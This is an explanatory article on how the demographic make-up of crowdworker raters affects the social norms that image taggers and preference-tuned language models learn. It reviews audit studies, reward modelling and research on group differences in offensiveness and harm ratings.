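# Whether the make-up of a crowd changes the social norms an AI system learns

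## What does it mean for a machine to learn a social norm from a crowd?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems rely on people to label the photographs and sentences from which a system learns, choose between a chatbot's answers, and check a finished system's output. Many of these people are crowdworkers, whom companies and researchers hire online for small tasks. Some of this work requires little more than looking, such as saying whether a picture contains a dog. Much of it requires judging what is acceptable, and people of different countries, ages or politics may well disagree about that. Whoever assembles the crowd may therefore be unintentionally choosing the standards that the system follows.

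An image tagger is software that returns descriptive words for a picture. If someone uploads a portrait of a young man, one of those words might be "good-looking". The label would probably be acceptable on a dating site. In a tool that recruiters use to sort applicants, many people would object to it, including people who agree that he is good-looking, even though only the setting has changed. In 2023, researchers asked crowdworkers of different countries and genders about labels of this kind.

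### Norms and verdicts

A social norm is a shared expectation about what is acceptable in a given setting. In *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri holds that a rule is a social norm only if enough people believe that it exists and applies to a type of situation, and expect enough others to follow it. People then prefer to comply on condition that others do. In this sense, a recruiter who ignores applicants' looks is following a norm if she does so partly because she expects other recruiters to do the same. People who break a norm face informal penalties, from gossip to ostracism.

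A crowd's ratings are somewhat indirect evidence about its social norms. A rater (anyone who judges a system's outputs or labels its data) who rejects "good-looking" in hiring has reported a personal belief about what ought to happen, which can differ from what the rater thinks other people expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes interviews in which every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Their own views suggest that there seems to be no norm against unmarried tenants, although there may be one judging by what they expect of their peers.

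*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines a behaviour as normative when a conventional pattern of approval and disapproval, spread over much of society, encourages it. On this definition, ratings seem similar to the reactions that sustain norms, since a rater's thumbs-down is itself a small act of disapproval. But a few hundred ratings reveal a norm only if they match the wider pattern, and whether they do depends on who the raters are.

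Their account also suggests why developers would teach norms by example. People can state some norms as rules, but others have no standard wording, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, even though members of a community mostly agree about which instances go wrong. A developer cannot write such a norm into a program, but can collect judgments of instances and train a system to reproduce them. "Learning a norm" can then mean only that the system's outputs come to vary with the setting in the way that people approve. For example, the tagger returns "good-looking" for the dating site but not for the recruiter, and it can do this without having any expectations about other taggers.

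It is easy to confuse descriptive questions, which are about what is the case, with normative questions, which are about what is acceptable. Whether "good-looking" fits the man in the photo is a descriptive question, while whether a hiring tool should use the label is a normative one. It would be convenient if the normative answer followed logically from the descriptive one. For example, if a building bans large dogs, people could judge whether the dog in a picture is large, and software could then apply the ban.

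Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this shortcut and found that it fails. They invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for apartment buildings and a policy for forum comments, each of which forbade three features. For each code they took 2,000 images or short texts and collected judgments from 20 raters per item under each of two conditions. In the descriptive condition, raters said which of the three features were present without seeing the code, and the researchers counted a violation if a rater ticked any of them. In the normative condition, raters saw the code and said whether the item broke it.

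The two procedures gave different results, although logically they should agree. The share of raters whose answers amounted to "violation" differed by about 10 percentage points on average for clothing and comments and about 20 for meals and pets, and the descriptive condition usually produced more violations. Telling the descriptive raters about the setting (that the clothes were for an office or school, say) did not remove the gap. The researchers suggest, as one interpretation, that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone. Either way, a developer learns rather little about hiring by asking people whether the man in the portrait is good-looking.

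### How judgments reach a system

One way a crowd's judgments can affect a system is through an audit, a systematic check of the system's behaviour from its outputs, often without access to its workings. For the tagger, an auditor would run a large set of portraits through the software, show raters the resulting labels and the intended use, and count the objections. The raters' judgments don't change the software by themselves, so somebody has to act on them. The vendor might delete a label the raters objected to, or a client might switch the tagger off.

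Li and Kingsley (2023) note that audits by ordinary users have led major technology companies to change or stop using algorithms, and have led lawmakers to propose new policies. Turning a complaint into a change takes some work, and *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that helps users notice harms and report them in a form that practitioners can use. *Beyond Bias Detection*, a paper on the oversight of public algorithms, treats good auditors as "normative agents" who expose conflicts between values as well as errors. If that is right, a different group of auditors could reach different findings even if everyone in both groups were careful and honest.

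Auditors study AI systems from the outside largely because they have to. *Machine behaviour* (2019), by Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, proposed a field of that name that would study what AI systems do in particular environments, much as ethologists study animals. The paper gave practical reasons for this approach. Companies keep their code and training data secret, so the public can often observe only a system's inputs and outputs, and even researchers who have the code may be unable to predict the outputs. In Quanta Magazine's *Iyad Rahwan Is the Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Rahwan said that a hugely important side of machines has nothing to do with how they are built. But researchers who set up fake accounts to probe a platform may breach its terms of service, and when *Machine behaviour* came out it was unclear whether that could expose them to criminal penalties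 in the United States.

When a tagger calls applicants good-looking, the cause may be its training data, its algorithm or some combination of the two. An audit of its outputs alone will not establish whether it learned to do this from an earlier crowd. Rahwan and colleagues make sorting out these causes a central task of the field.

Training is the more direct route. In the simplest case, raters produce labels for a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. They look at portraits with their tags and mark each tag as acceptable or unacceptable for hiring. Because raters disagree, the developer needs a method of aggregation, a rule that combines their judgments into one label, score or training signal (majority vote is common). The training procedure then adjusts the classifier until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, and the classifier can then label portraits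 that no rater saw. In *Whose Ground Truth?*, Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021) stress that these labels keep shaping systems long after the workers have left, although crowdwork platforms tend to treat the workers as interchangeable. They add that a developer who wants labels to follow a platform's written policy may instruct raters to set their own experience aside. Who the raters are should presumably matter less in that case, to the extent that people can follow such an instruction.

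A language model needs a different arrangement, because an open-ended request has no fixed list of right answers. Suppose a recruiter asks a chatbot to summarise an application that includes the portrait. One draft mentions the applicant's looks and another leaves them out. Preference tuning is further training of a language model on people's ratings of, or choices between, drafts like these. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, set out the usual recipe:

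1. The developer starts from a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, and may first train it on examples of good answers.
2. The model produces several answers to the same request, and raters say which they prefer. Usually they compare two answers, though one project had them compare up to nine.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. It takes in an answer and returns a score, higher for answers that raters would tend to prefer.
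4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The scores have a fairly simple meaning in one common version. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers, the difference between them stands for the log odds that a rater prefers A:

*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln [ P(A preferred) / P(B preferred) ]

If raters choose the draft without the remark about looks three times in four, the odds are three to one, and its score should exceed the other draft's by ln 3, or about 1.1. If they split evenly, the difference should be zero, and this comparison does not push training towards either draft. The last step uses the reward model's scores in place of the raters' judgments, on any number of answers the raters never read.

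Kirk and colleagues observe that the comparison tasks mostly gave raters no way to say that neither answer was good, which may be a particular problem when the question is harm. Choosing between two drafts ranks them but doesn't show whether either is acceptable, so preferences are less direct evidence of norms than the verdicts in an audit. Almost all of the 50 language-model papers in this part of the survey used crowdworkers as raters, hired through marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Upwork or through data-labelling companies. At least 13 also relied on their own authors for some of the work. The search for papers ended in February 2023, so these counts describe the early years of the technique.

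### When the make-up of the crowd matters

Crowd composition means the shares of different kinds of people among the raters, weighted by how many judgments each supplies, so a crowd of fifty women and fifty men is mostly male if the men supply nine in ten judgments. A composition effect is the change in a verdict or a trained system that comes from changing only who the raters are. A trained system can show this effect only if groups judge differently, the difference remains after their judgments are aggregated, and training carries it into the system's behaviour.

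Two groups can disagree about a norm without the crowd's make-up changing the result of a majority vote. In an invented example, 80% of one group and 40% of another object to the label "good-looking" in hiring, and everyone supplies the same number of judgments. In an even mix, 60% object and a majority vote bars the label. If nine in ten raters come from the more tolerant group, 44% object and the label passes. If 60% of the tolerant group objected instead of 40%, a decent survey would still detect the difference between the groups. But a majority would object in every possible mix, so the crowd's make-up would no longer affect whether the label is barred.

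Changing some of the labels may not change what a system learns. The changed labels may be too few to affect a classifier trained on many thousands of others. A language model also retains what it learned from earlier training text, which may conflict with the new labels. Finding out whether the crowd makes a difference requires training the system on each crowd's judgments and comparing its behavior.

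In a typical audit study, researchers take a finished tagger, show its labels to people from several groups and compare their verdicts. If the verdicts differ, the researchers have good evidence that the groups judge differently. That can matter a good deal for the audit, since a different verdict may lead the vendor to a different decision. But it isn't evidence that taggers trained on different groups would behave differently, because the researchers didn't train any.

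There is some reason to expect differences in labels to affect what a model learns. Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on their two sets of labels, descriptive and normative, and tested them all against fresh normative judgments. The classifiers trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations in all four settings, though the accuracy gap was noisier for forum comments. On average, accuracy fell by about as much as when the researchers corrupted 20 to 40% of the labels or discarded 50 to 95% of the data. This is a large effect, but it came from changing the wording of the question. The raters in every condition came from Mechanical Turk, and the experiment did not compare groups of raters, although the researchers expect normative judgments to vary across groups, cultures, geography and time. To measure the effect of a crowd's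 make-up, researchers would need to keep the question fixed, change the raters, retrain the classifier and compare its decisions.

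## Do different crowds accept different labels from an image tagger?

*Auditing Machine Behaviors: Does a diverse crowd result in different social norms?* is a 2023 study that appeared at BESC, a conference on behavioural and social computing. The researchers asked crowdworkers which of an image tagger's labels would be acceptable in a hiring scenario and a dating scenario, then compared the answers by the workers' country of residence and gender. The labels judged acceptable differed with both the scenario and the workers' demographics.

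The scenario affects verdicts roughly as the "good-looking" example suggests. The effect of demographics is harder for a vendor to handle. A vendor could ask one crowd which labels to bar from hiring tools and sell the resulting filter everywhere. That would work if only the scenario mattered, but if verdicts also depend on who is judging, the filter carries the standards of whichever crowd the vendor hired.

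Nobody retrained a tagger on the verdicts, so the study is evidence only about what people say when they look at a tagger's output.

### An audit with two kinds of question

*KeepA(n)I* (Christoforou, Nicolaou and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform for running audits of this kind. The user starts with an intended context and a process that contains an image tagger, such as a tool that screens job applicants. The platform then uses a crowd to answer descriptive and normative questions about the tagger's behaviour.

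The descriptive questions are about which stereotypes appear in the output. Fast Forward's *KeepA(n)I*, an interview with Jahna Otterbacher, one of the project's researchers, gives the example of a tagger that labels pictures of women "nurse" more often than "doctor". The normative questions are about whether a given crowd considers such behaviour a problem in the intended context. Suppose a tagger calls women "pretty" far more often than it calls men "handsome". Raters might all agree that it does this, but object to it in a hiring tool and accept it on a dating site. Balagopalan and colleagues found that developers cannot safely work out people's normative judgments from their descriptive ones, so there is good reason to ask for both.

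A verdict from the platform is therefore specific to a particular crowd and context, and reporting it that way seems right given the 2023 result. It also means a company could keep trying different crowds until one approves of its product, unless somebody else chooses the crowd or the company has to disclose who was in it.

In the interview, Otterbacher expected developers and practitioners to use the results to find and correct social biases in their systems. The 2025 paper is aimed at a broader set of stakeholders, so that people other than the developer can also scrutinise a system. An earlier platform, *OpenTag* (2020), also combined auditing with crowdsourcing, and let users upload their own pictures for analysis.

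### Six taggers and two crowds describe the same faces

Otterbacher and her colleagues had spent several years studying how taggers and crowdworkers describe people. In *Social B(eye)as*, Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues (2019) collected descriptions of 597 portraits from six commercial taggers (Amazon, Clarifai, Google, Imagga, IBM and Microsoft) and from crowdworkers in India and the United States. The portraits came from the Chicago Face Database, which psychologists built for research on topics such as stereotyping. Everyone in it wears the same grey T-shirt against the same white background, so clothes and scenery cannot explain why two people receive different words.

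The researchers modelled the workers' instructions on the companies' descriptions of their taggers. For each portrait, three workers in each country each wrote ten words or two-word phrases. The 107 workers in India earned 20 cents per portrait, and the 116 in the United States earned 30 cents. The researchers then sorted the words into 21 categories to compare how much of a description goes to each topic.

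For one portrait of a young woman, the Indian workers' words included "beautiful", "wheatish complexion" and "thick lips", and the American workers' included "pretty girl", "brown skin" and "makeup free". Clarifai returned "cute" and "pretty", and Imagga returned "attractive" and "sexy". Amazon's tagger returned only words like "person", "face" and "freckle", and Microsoft's returned "donut". A recruiter who doesn't want remarks on looks could apparently avoid some of them by choosing a different tagger. Kyriakou, Barlas and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Proprietary Image Tagging Algorithms*, also found that the six taggers differ in how they tag people, including whether their tags judge physical appearance.

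The workers described what they saw, and nobody asked them whether a recruiter should see "pretty girl" next to an application, so the two crowds' words shouldn't be read as two sets of norms. The instructions also invited some interpretation, since the worked example, a photo of a man with a camel, included "love" and "traveler" alongside "rope". Three workers per country described each portrait, so a single worker who likes to comment on looks can put such a comment into the data. The dataset does show that workers in both countries volunteered evaluations when asked a descriptive question.

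Findings about particular commercial taggers also go out of date. When Barlas, Krahn and colleagues repeated earlier experiments after three years, the services used gender-related tags more accurately overall, but their error rates were still higher for images of Black people.

### Which description is fairer?

The group also ran an experiment that asked for a judgment closer to a normative one. In *What Makes an Image Tagger Fair?*, Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues (2019) showed 320 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States a portrait with two descriptions, one from Clarifai's tagger and one from American crowdworkers. The participants did not know that a machine had written one of the descriptions. The researchers asked them to imagine a dating site that uses automatic tags to make profiles searchable, say which description was "more fair" in that context, and explain why.

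Two pilot studies came first, both about tagging a personal photo collection and using portraits of two average-looking women. Clarifai's tags for each woman included "man" and "child", and only five of 80 participants thought its description was the fairer of the two. Many participants explained simply that the tags were wrong. The researchers then removed all words about gender and age from both descriptions to find out what people care about besides obvious errors. After this change, ten of 80 participants thought Clarifai's description was fairer.

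In the main experiment, 20 women and 20 men judged each of eight portraits. The crowdworkers' description seemed fairer to 213 participants (67%) and Clarifai's to 99 (31%), while eight could not tell. The table gives the share who chose the crowdworkers' description.

| Person in the portrait | Average-looking | Attractive |
|---|---|---|
| Black woman | 78% | 70% |
| White woman | 93% | 48% |
| Black man | 65% | 78% |
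| White man | 75% | 28% |

For the white faces, support for the human description was more than 40 percentage points lower when the person was attractive. There was no comparable drop for the Black faces. With 40 people per portrait, differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance in who took part. But each cell of the table contains only one portrait with one pair of descriptions, so the face, the words, or both could have caused the differences. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot say which characteristics were responsible.

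The crowdworkers were sometimes rude, which could explain much of the table. They gave the attractive white woman "bigger ears" and "lip mole", and the attractive white man "angry" and "messy hair", while Clarifai called both of them "fine-looking" and "friendly". Among the other six portraits, the human description scored lowest for an average-looking Black man, for whom the crowdworkers had written "big lips" and "mugshot". Participants' reasons also fit this explanation. Of those who preferred Clarifai's description, 30% mentioned whether the words were nice or offensive, compared with 7% of those who preferred the human one. On this reading, people were reacting to tact at least as much as to the race or looks of the person in the picture. Tact doesn't explain everything, since Clarifai also called the attractive Black man "fine-looking" and "friendly", and 78% still preferred a human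 description that included "tired" and "average skin".

The experiment found less effect of setting and crowd than the 2023 study did. For the two portraits used in both the second pilot and the main experiment, changing the setting from a photo collection to a dating site hardly affected people's choices. Ten of 80 people preferred Clarifai's words in the pilot, and at most 12 of 80 did for the dating site. Neither setting is as sensitive as hiring, however. Barlas and colleagues also found no relationship between participants' gender and the description they chose, but a sample of 160 women and 160 men could easily miss a real gap of ten percentage points. Everyone lived in the United States, so the experiment could not test for differences between countries.

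Men and women differed slightly in their reasons, with men mentioning the person's physical characteristics more often (51% against 40%). That was the only significant difference among the themes the researchers compared, and it only just reached significance, so it may well be a fluke. Disagreement within the crowd is easier to see. Some participants thought subjective words such as "cute" were unfair, and others thought they made a description fairer, especially for dating.

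### The raters have stereotypes too

When people judge whether an image tagger stereotypes, it matters whether they stereotype too. Otterbacher (2018) tested this in *Social Cues, Social Biases*, using a theory from social psychology. According to the theory, people use abstract words, such as "professional" or "friendly", to describe someone who fits their expectations, and concrete details, such as clothing, to describe someone who doesn't. Abstract words suggest lasting traits, so this habit tends to keep stereotypes in place. The theory also predicts that people use abstract words for their own group's good qualities.

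The experiment used 12 photographs of smiling people in uniform. For each of three jobs (bartender, firefighter and police officer), there was a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man. Half of the tasks just asked workers on Mechanical Turk to describe the photo. The other half also showed three "popular tags", which were always "smile", "strong" and "clever". Otterbacher had chosen these words herself to hint to workers at the purpose of the task. She analysed 1,260 descriptions, all by white native English speakers in the United States, and measured, among other things, how many of the words were strongly subjective.

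Without the popular tags, there was little to see. White bartenders received more subjective words than Black bartenders, but there was no such difference for firefighters or police officers, and male and female workers used subjective words at similar rates. With the popular tags, several differences appeared:

- Women used more subjective words than men for all three jobs. The worker's gender accounted for about 8% of the variation in descriptions of bartenders, 4% for police officers and 2% for firefighters.
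- Male bartenders and firefighters received more subjective words than female ones, and white bartenders again received more than Black ones.
- White men used more subjective words for other white men than for everyone else, and more often commented on their character or mood. White women showed no such preference for white women.

The increase in flattering words was uneven across the photographs, in broadly the way the theory predicts, so it probably didn't happen just because workers had been shown flattering words. A more serious worry is that each job had only one photo of each kind of person, so the white bartenders may have looked friendlier for reasons unrelated to race. The direction of the bias also varies between studies. In an earlier analysis of existing image collections, Otterbacher found that workers used more subjective and evaluative language for women than for men, the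 reverse of what happened here with bartenders and firefighters. It is probably safer to conclude that workers' descriptions vary with the race and gender of the person in the photo than to rely on any particular pattern.

The most useful result about crowd composition is that its effect depended heavily on a small feature of the task. Replacing half of the men with women would have made the descriptions more subjective when the popular tags were on the screen, but would have made no detectable difference when they weren't. A difference in how two crowds describe people on one task may therefore not carry over to a slightly different one. Otterbacher expects algorithms to learn the stereotypes in such data, but the experiment examined only the data.

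Hiring more raters would not necessarily help. Extra raters cancel out careless mistakes, but a majority vote does not remove a bias that most raters share. Otterbacher cites a study of Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers classify pictures of galaxies, where the majority's answer was wrong in up to 23% of tasks. Astronomers could detect those errors because a galaxy's shape does not depend on what volunteers think. No equivalent check exists for whether it is acceptable for a hiring tool to call an applicant good-looking, so it is hard to separate a crowd's norms from its prejudices.

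Researchers can still look for the prejudices directly. In *A Crowdsourcing Approach for Identifying Potential Stereotypes in the Collected Data*, Christoforou, Orphanou and colleagues (2024) had workers give categorical answers about pictures of people and also tag them in their own words. They used both to assess how far the tags matched stereotypical beliefs about gender, age and body weight, and they suggest applying the analysis to similar existing datasets. This could warn a developer that a crowd's labels need checking, but the developer would still need someone's normative judgment to decide which of the flagged labels are harmful.

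Using a crowd's preferences as the standard can therefore build in the unfairness that an audit is supposed to catch. Suppose the dating site had used whichever description the participants in the fairness experiment preferred for each portrait. Both attractive white people would have kept Clarifai's tags, while both attractive Black people would have been given the crowdworkers' tags instead. A search for "fine-looking" would then return the white man and the white woman but not the Black man, although Clarifai had given him the same tag.

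## How much do judgments differ between groups, and what else can explain the difference?

The fairness experiment used eight portraits and raters from a single country, so it gives little idea of how far groups usually disagree. Researchers have measured this on a larger scale for social media comments, chatbot conversations and generated pictures. Their raters judged whether something was offensive or harmful, not whether a recruiter should see it, but the two judgments are similar enough for the results to be a useful guide. Groups differed in nearly all of these studies, but most of the differences were small, and people within the same group disagreed a great deal.

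### Beliefs and identities

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) asked 641 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five contained swear words, and five were in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. The workers also filled in questionnaires about their attitudes, including a scale of racist beliefs that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

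The table shows how much of the variation in workers' offensiveness ratings of the anti-Black posts is associated with each characteristic separately. The shares are calculated from the correlations and effect sizes in the paper (squaring a correlation gives the share). They overlap, so they can't be added up.

| Characteristic | Who found the posts more offensive | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
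| Racist beliefs | People with lower scores | 26% |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | People with higher scores | 20% |
| Support for free offensive speech | People with lower scores | 16% |
| Politics | Liberals | 14% |
| Gender | Women | 2–3% |
| Race | Black workers | 1% |

Beliefs predicted ratings far better than gender or race did, partly because the belief scales and the rating task measure nearly the same thing. For example, one of the five posts claims that anti-Black racism isn't a big deal, and someone who denies that racial inequality exists presumably agrees with it. The result still matters when choosing raters, because a crowd perfectly balanced by race and gender could lean heavily towards one set of beliefs.

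Conservatives found the anti-Black posts less offensive than liberals did but found swearing more offensive, so neither group was consistently stricter. Black and white workers did not differ detectably in how offensive they found African American English, although the researchers had expected them to.

The first study used only fifteen posts, so the results for each category depend on which five the researchers picked. Sap and colleagues therefore ran a second study with 571 posts and 173 workers, in which six people rated each post. Attitudes again predicted ratings of anti-Black posts, but the associations were smaller, and the researchers reported no significant association between these ratings and politics, gender or race. Conservatives did rate posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. The second study is closer to how developers build real datasets, so it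 is probably the better guide to them, though a study with 173 raters could easily miss a modest effect.

In a 2023 study of misogyny, right-leaning workers marked more tweets as hate speech than left-leaning workers did, the opposite of what the results for anti-Black posts might suggest. For *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues had 109 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States label tweets from a set of 140 aimed at seven public figures. In the first phase, each worker marked 15 tweets as hate speech or not. In the second, each worker sorted another 15 into five types of hate speech or none. Right-leaning workers marked 42% of tweets as hate speech in the first phase and 68% in the second, compared with 29% and 45% for left-leaning workers.

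The political difference may exist because some workers objected out of protectiveness. Workers who scored higher on benevolent sexism, which includes the belief that women need protection, also marked more tweets as hate speech. The researchers did not test whether this explains the difference.

Left-leaning workers agreed with the research team's own labels more often than right-leaning workers did (70% against 63% in the first phase). The researchers call this agreement "accuracy" but acknowledge that expert labels of hate speech are not ground truth. The result shows whose judgments most resembled the experts', which is useful to a developer who wants labels like the experts'.

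### Chatbot conversations and generated pictures

Most datasets have three to five raters per item, which is too few to compare groups on the same item. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) avoided this by having every rater judge every item. 104 raters in the United States answered 16 safety questions about each of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. If a "yes" to any question counts as a verdict of "unsafe", a third of the 36,400 verdicts were "unsafe".

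The company's trust and safety experts had also labelled the conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of them. In nearly all of these cases, the expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe". The experts also write the guidelines for raters, so they differ from the crowd in training and purpose as well as background.

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest recent measurement of differences between demographic groups. Its dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 AI-generated pictures, each with the written prompt that produced it. The researchers recruited 23 to 25 people for each of 30 combinations of gender, age band and ethnicity, and 637 raters remained after quality checks. Each rated about 50 pictures on a five-point scale, once for how harmful they found the picture and once for how harmful they thought others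 would find it.

The researchers reported each difference as the probability that a random person from one group gives a higher score than a random person from another. Ties count as half, so 50% means that neither group tends to score higher. In DIVE, when raters scored how harmful they themselves found the pictures, the probability was 55% for a woman against a man, 57% for a Black rater against a white rater, and 50.3% for someone aged 18 to 27 against someone aged 44 or over. Knowing two people's gender or ethnicity would therefore help a little in guessing which of them gave the higher score, while knowing their age would help hardly at all.

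The gender difference in Sap and colleagues' first study would be about 59% on this scale, assuming ratings roughly follow a bell curve. That study averaged each person's ratings over five posts, which removes some noise and makes groups easier to tell apart, so the two results are fairly close.

Combinations of characteristics sometimes revealed differences that age alone would have missed. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everybody else, so a value above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. The value was 1.04 for the youngest raters as a whole, but 1.39 for the youngest Black raters and 1.30 for Black raters aged 28 to 43. Of the 15 combinations of age and ethnicity, only these two groups of Black raters still had significant results after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

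DIVE probably overstates how much people disagree about ordinary pictures. The researchers took the pictures from a collection of deliberately harmful examples and preferred those on which six earlier judgments were most evenly split. Such borderline cases leave the most room for groups to differ. Choosing them was reasonable, because they are also where a developer most needs to know whose judgment to use.

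### Differences between countries

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset built to compare countries. In it, 4,309 people in 21 countries rated 4,554 English-language comments, and the researchers grouped the countries into eight regions. Each person rated 40 comments on a scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Five of the 40 were obviously harmless and served as attention checks.

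Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) used the same data in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* and found significant differences between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. Testing 28 pairs at the 5% level would produce one or two false positives on average, so chance is unlikely to explain 25. The differences remained when the researchers accounted for age, gender or socioeconomic status.

The gaps between regions were still small compared with the spread of opinion inside each region. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating was 1.19 in the Arab countries and 0.80 in Oceania. Individual ratings had standard deviations of 1.48 and 1.19 in these regions, three to four times the 0.39-point gap between the averages. Region explained 0.7% of the variance in ratings and country 2.9%, while differences between individuals explained 39.5%.

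*D3CODE* also lists comments that split the regions evenly. For example, a majority of raters in North America and Latin America thought a comment about transgender athletes was offensive, while a majority in Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa did not. The researchers take such cases to show that recruiting from one region could produce a very different dataset. But the design guaranteed only three raters per region for each comment. If every rater, regardless of region, had a 50% chance of calling a comment offensive, the eight regions would still split four against four on 27% of such comments. Individual examples like this one are therefore weak evidence of regional differences, even though the differences in average ratings are well established.

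### Why a group average predicts individuals poorly

Regions can differ reliably even though region explains less than 1% of the variance. Suppose, as an invented example, that 45% of one large group and 55% of another accept the label "good-looking" in a hiring tool. Knowing a rater's group allows someone to guess the rater's answer correctly 55% of the time, compared with 50% without any information about the rater. In an even mix of the two groups, group explains only 1% of the variance in answers. Yet a majority vote would reject the label in the first group and accept it in the second.

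Statisticians use the term "ecological fallacy" for the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from a group's average. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested how much knowing someone's group helps to predict that person's ratings. They used 111,780 judgments of whether comments were toxic, made by 5,002 people in the United States, and compared three models:

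- The first model learned each rater's habits from that rater's own earlier judgments.
- The second also had a component shared by everyone in the same group, for example all women or everyone aged 25 to 34.
- The third had the same components as the second, but the researchers had shuffled people between groups at random.

The second model did not predict ratings significantly better than the third for any group, though it should have if group membership carried extra information. For women, the three models scored 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4 on a 0-to-100 measure of accuracy.

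This is good evidence that people's judgments depend on more than their demographic survey answers, but the finding is narrower than the paper's title might suggest. The first model already had about 20 judgments from each person, and adding someone's gender to their ratings of other comments provides little new information. A developer choosing whom to hire usually has no such ratings, so group membership might help more. Orlikowski and colleagues also tested only gender, age, education and sexual orientation, one at a time. They did not test politics, which had a much larger association with ratings in Sap and colleagues' first study, or combinations such as being young and Black.

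Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, examined the harder case, in which both the raters and the comments are new to the model. They split a large hate-speech dataset into training and test sets in 1,400 ways and measured how much demographic information improved predictions for each split. It helped most when raters had largely agreed about the training comments but disagreed about the test comments. This makes some sense, since consistent training labels make a group's habits easier to learn, and the text alone is not enough to predict each rater's judgment when raters disagree.

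Even in a favourable division, demographic information raised the model's score only from 64.7 to 66.0, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Shuffled demographic information lowered the score slightly, so the gain came from the real groups. In an unfavourable division there was no gain. Adding demographic information to fine-tuned models changed their scores by less than one point on the large dataset, but by up to 7.5 points on a smaller one with 262 raters. Cai and Zafarani list a 2025 follow-up by Orlikowski and co-authors among several studies where such information gave only marginal gains or made predictions worse.

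A developer recruiting a crowd can't get "the female view" by hiring three women, because they may well disagree with each other as much as with any man. With several hundred women and several hundred men, individual differences of opinion largely average out, and any difference between the groups becomes visible.

### The wording of the question

Even a well-measured gap between two groups may have causes other than their norms, such as a difference in the question they were asked. In Balagopalan and colleagues' dress code and pet code experiments, changing only the question moved the share of "violation" judgments by 10 to 20 percentage points. Many of the demographic differences above are smaller than this, so if two studies recruit different crowds and also word their questions differently, we can't attribute the difference in their results to the crowds.

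In 2022, Paul Röttger and co-authors argued that developers should choose deliberately between two ways of instructing raters. Asking raters for their own opinions suits a project meant to find out what people think, while giving them a rule to apply suits one that needs consistent labels. (Röttger and co-authors call the first kind "descriptive", although it asks for opinions about what is offensive, which are normative judgments in the sense used here.) Sap and colleagues deliberately asked for opinions, so their results show how far the workers' views differ. The same workers might have differed less if they had been applying a moderation policy.

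Instructions that both groups read cannot create a gap by themselves, but their wording can widen or narrow one. *D3CODE* gave half of its raters a definition of "extremely offensive" language and let the other half use their own. The regional differences were somewhat smaller with the definition but remained significant. A definition seems to remove part of the gap at most, perhaps because people still have to decide what counts as "rude" or "vulgar".

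DIVE asked raters how harmful they found a picture themselves and how harmful they thought other people would find it. The probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man was 55% on the first question and 52% on the second, and the figure for Black and white raters fell from 57% to 53%. People apparently differ less in what they expect others to think than in what they think themselves. Since a social norm depends partly on expectations about others, the question about personal harm may overstate how much the groups' norms differ. But raters may also be bad at guessing what others find harmful.

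Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed nine other crowdworkers while they labelled tweets, and the interviews suggest how instructions affect labels. Several workers put the instructions ahead of their own opinions because a requester can reject their work and refuse to pay. One said she would follow the rules even when she disagreed that something was hate speech, although she also said she sometimes kept to her own judgment. Another said that earlier tasks had conditioned her to expect real hate speech to include a call to violence. Experienced workers' judgments may therefore partly reflect what previous requesters wanted.

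In the first phase of the same study, women marked 42% of tweets as hate speech and men 31%. In the second phase, which had detailed categories and examples, the difference was no longer significant. The added guidance may have brought men's and women's judgments closer together. But the second phase always came after the first and used different tweets, so practice or the choice of tweets could also explain the change.

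### Who takes part and who pays attention

A crowd recruited from a country is not a random sample of its people. Everyone in *D3CODE* belonged to an online survey panel and said they could read and write English well. In Egypt or Vietnam, such people may be younger, richer and more familiar with American internet culture than most of the population. That would tend to make countries look more alike than they are. Reading insults in a second language could instead make countries look more different than they are, if raters miss a joke or take a mild swear word for a severe one.

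Raters could select "I do not understand this message", which should have caught some of these problems. But people in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose it for about 6% of comments, and people in sub-Saharan Africa and the Chinese cultural region for about 2%. It seems unlikely that Americans understood American comments less well than Nigerians did. They may have been more willing to admit that they didn't understand. If so, the ratings from other regions include more guesses, and the analysis discarded uncertain answers at different rates in different regions.

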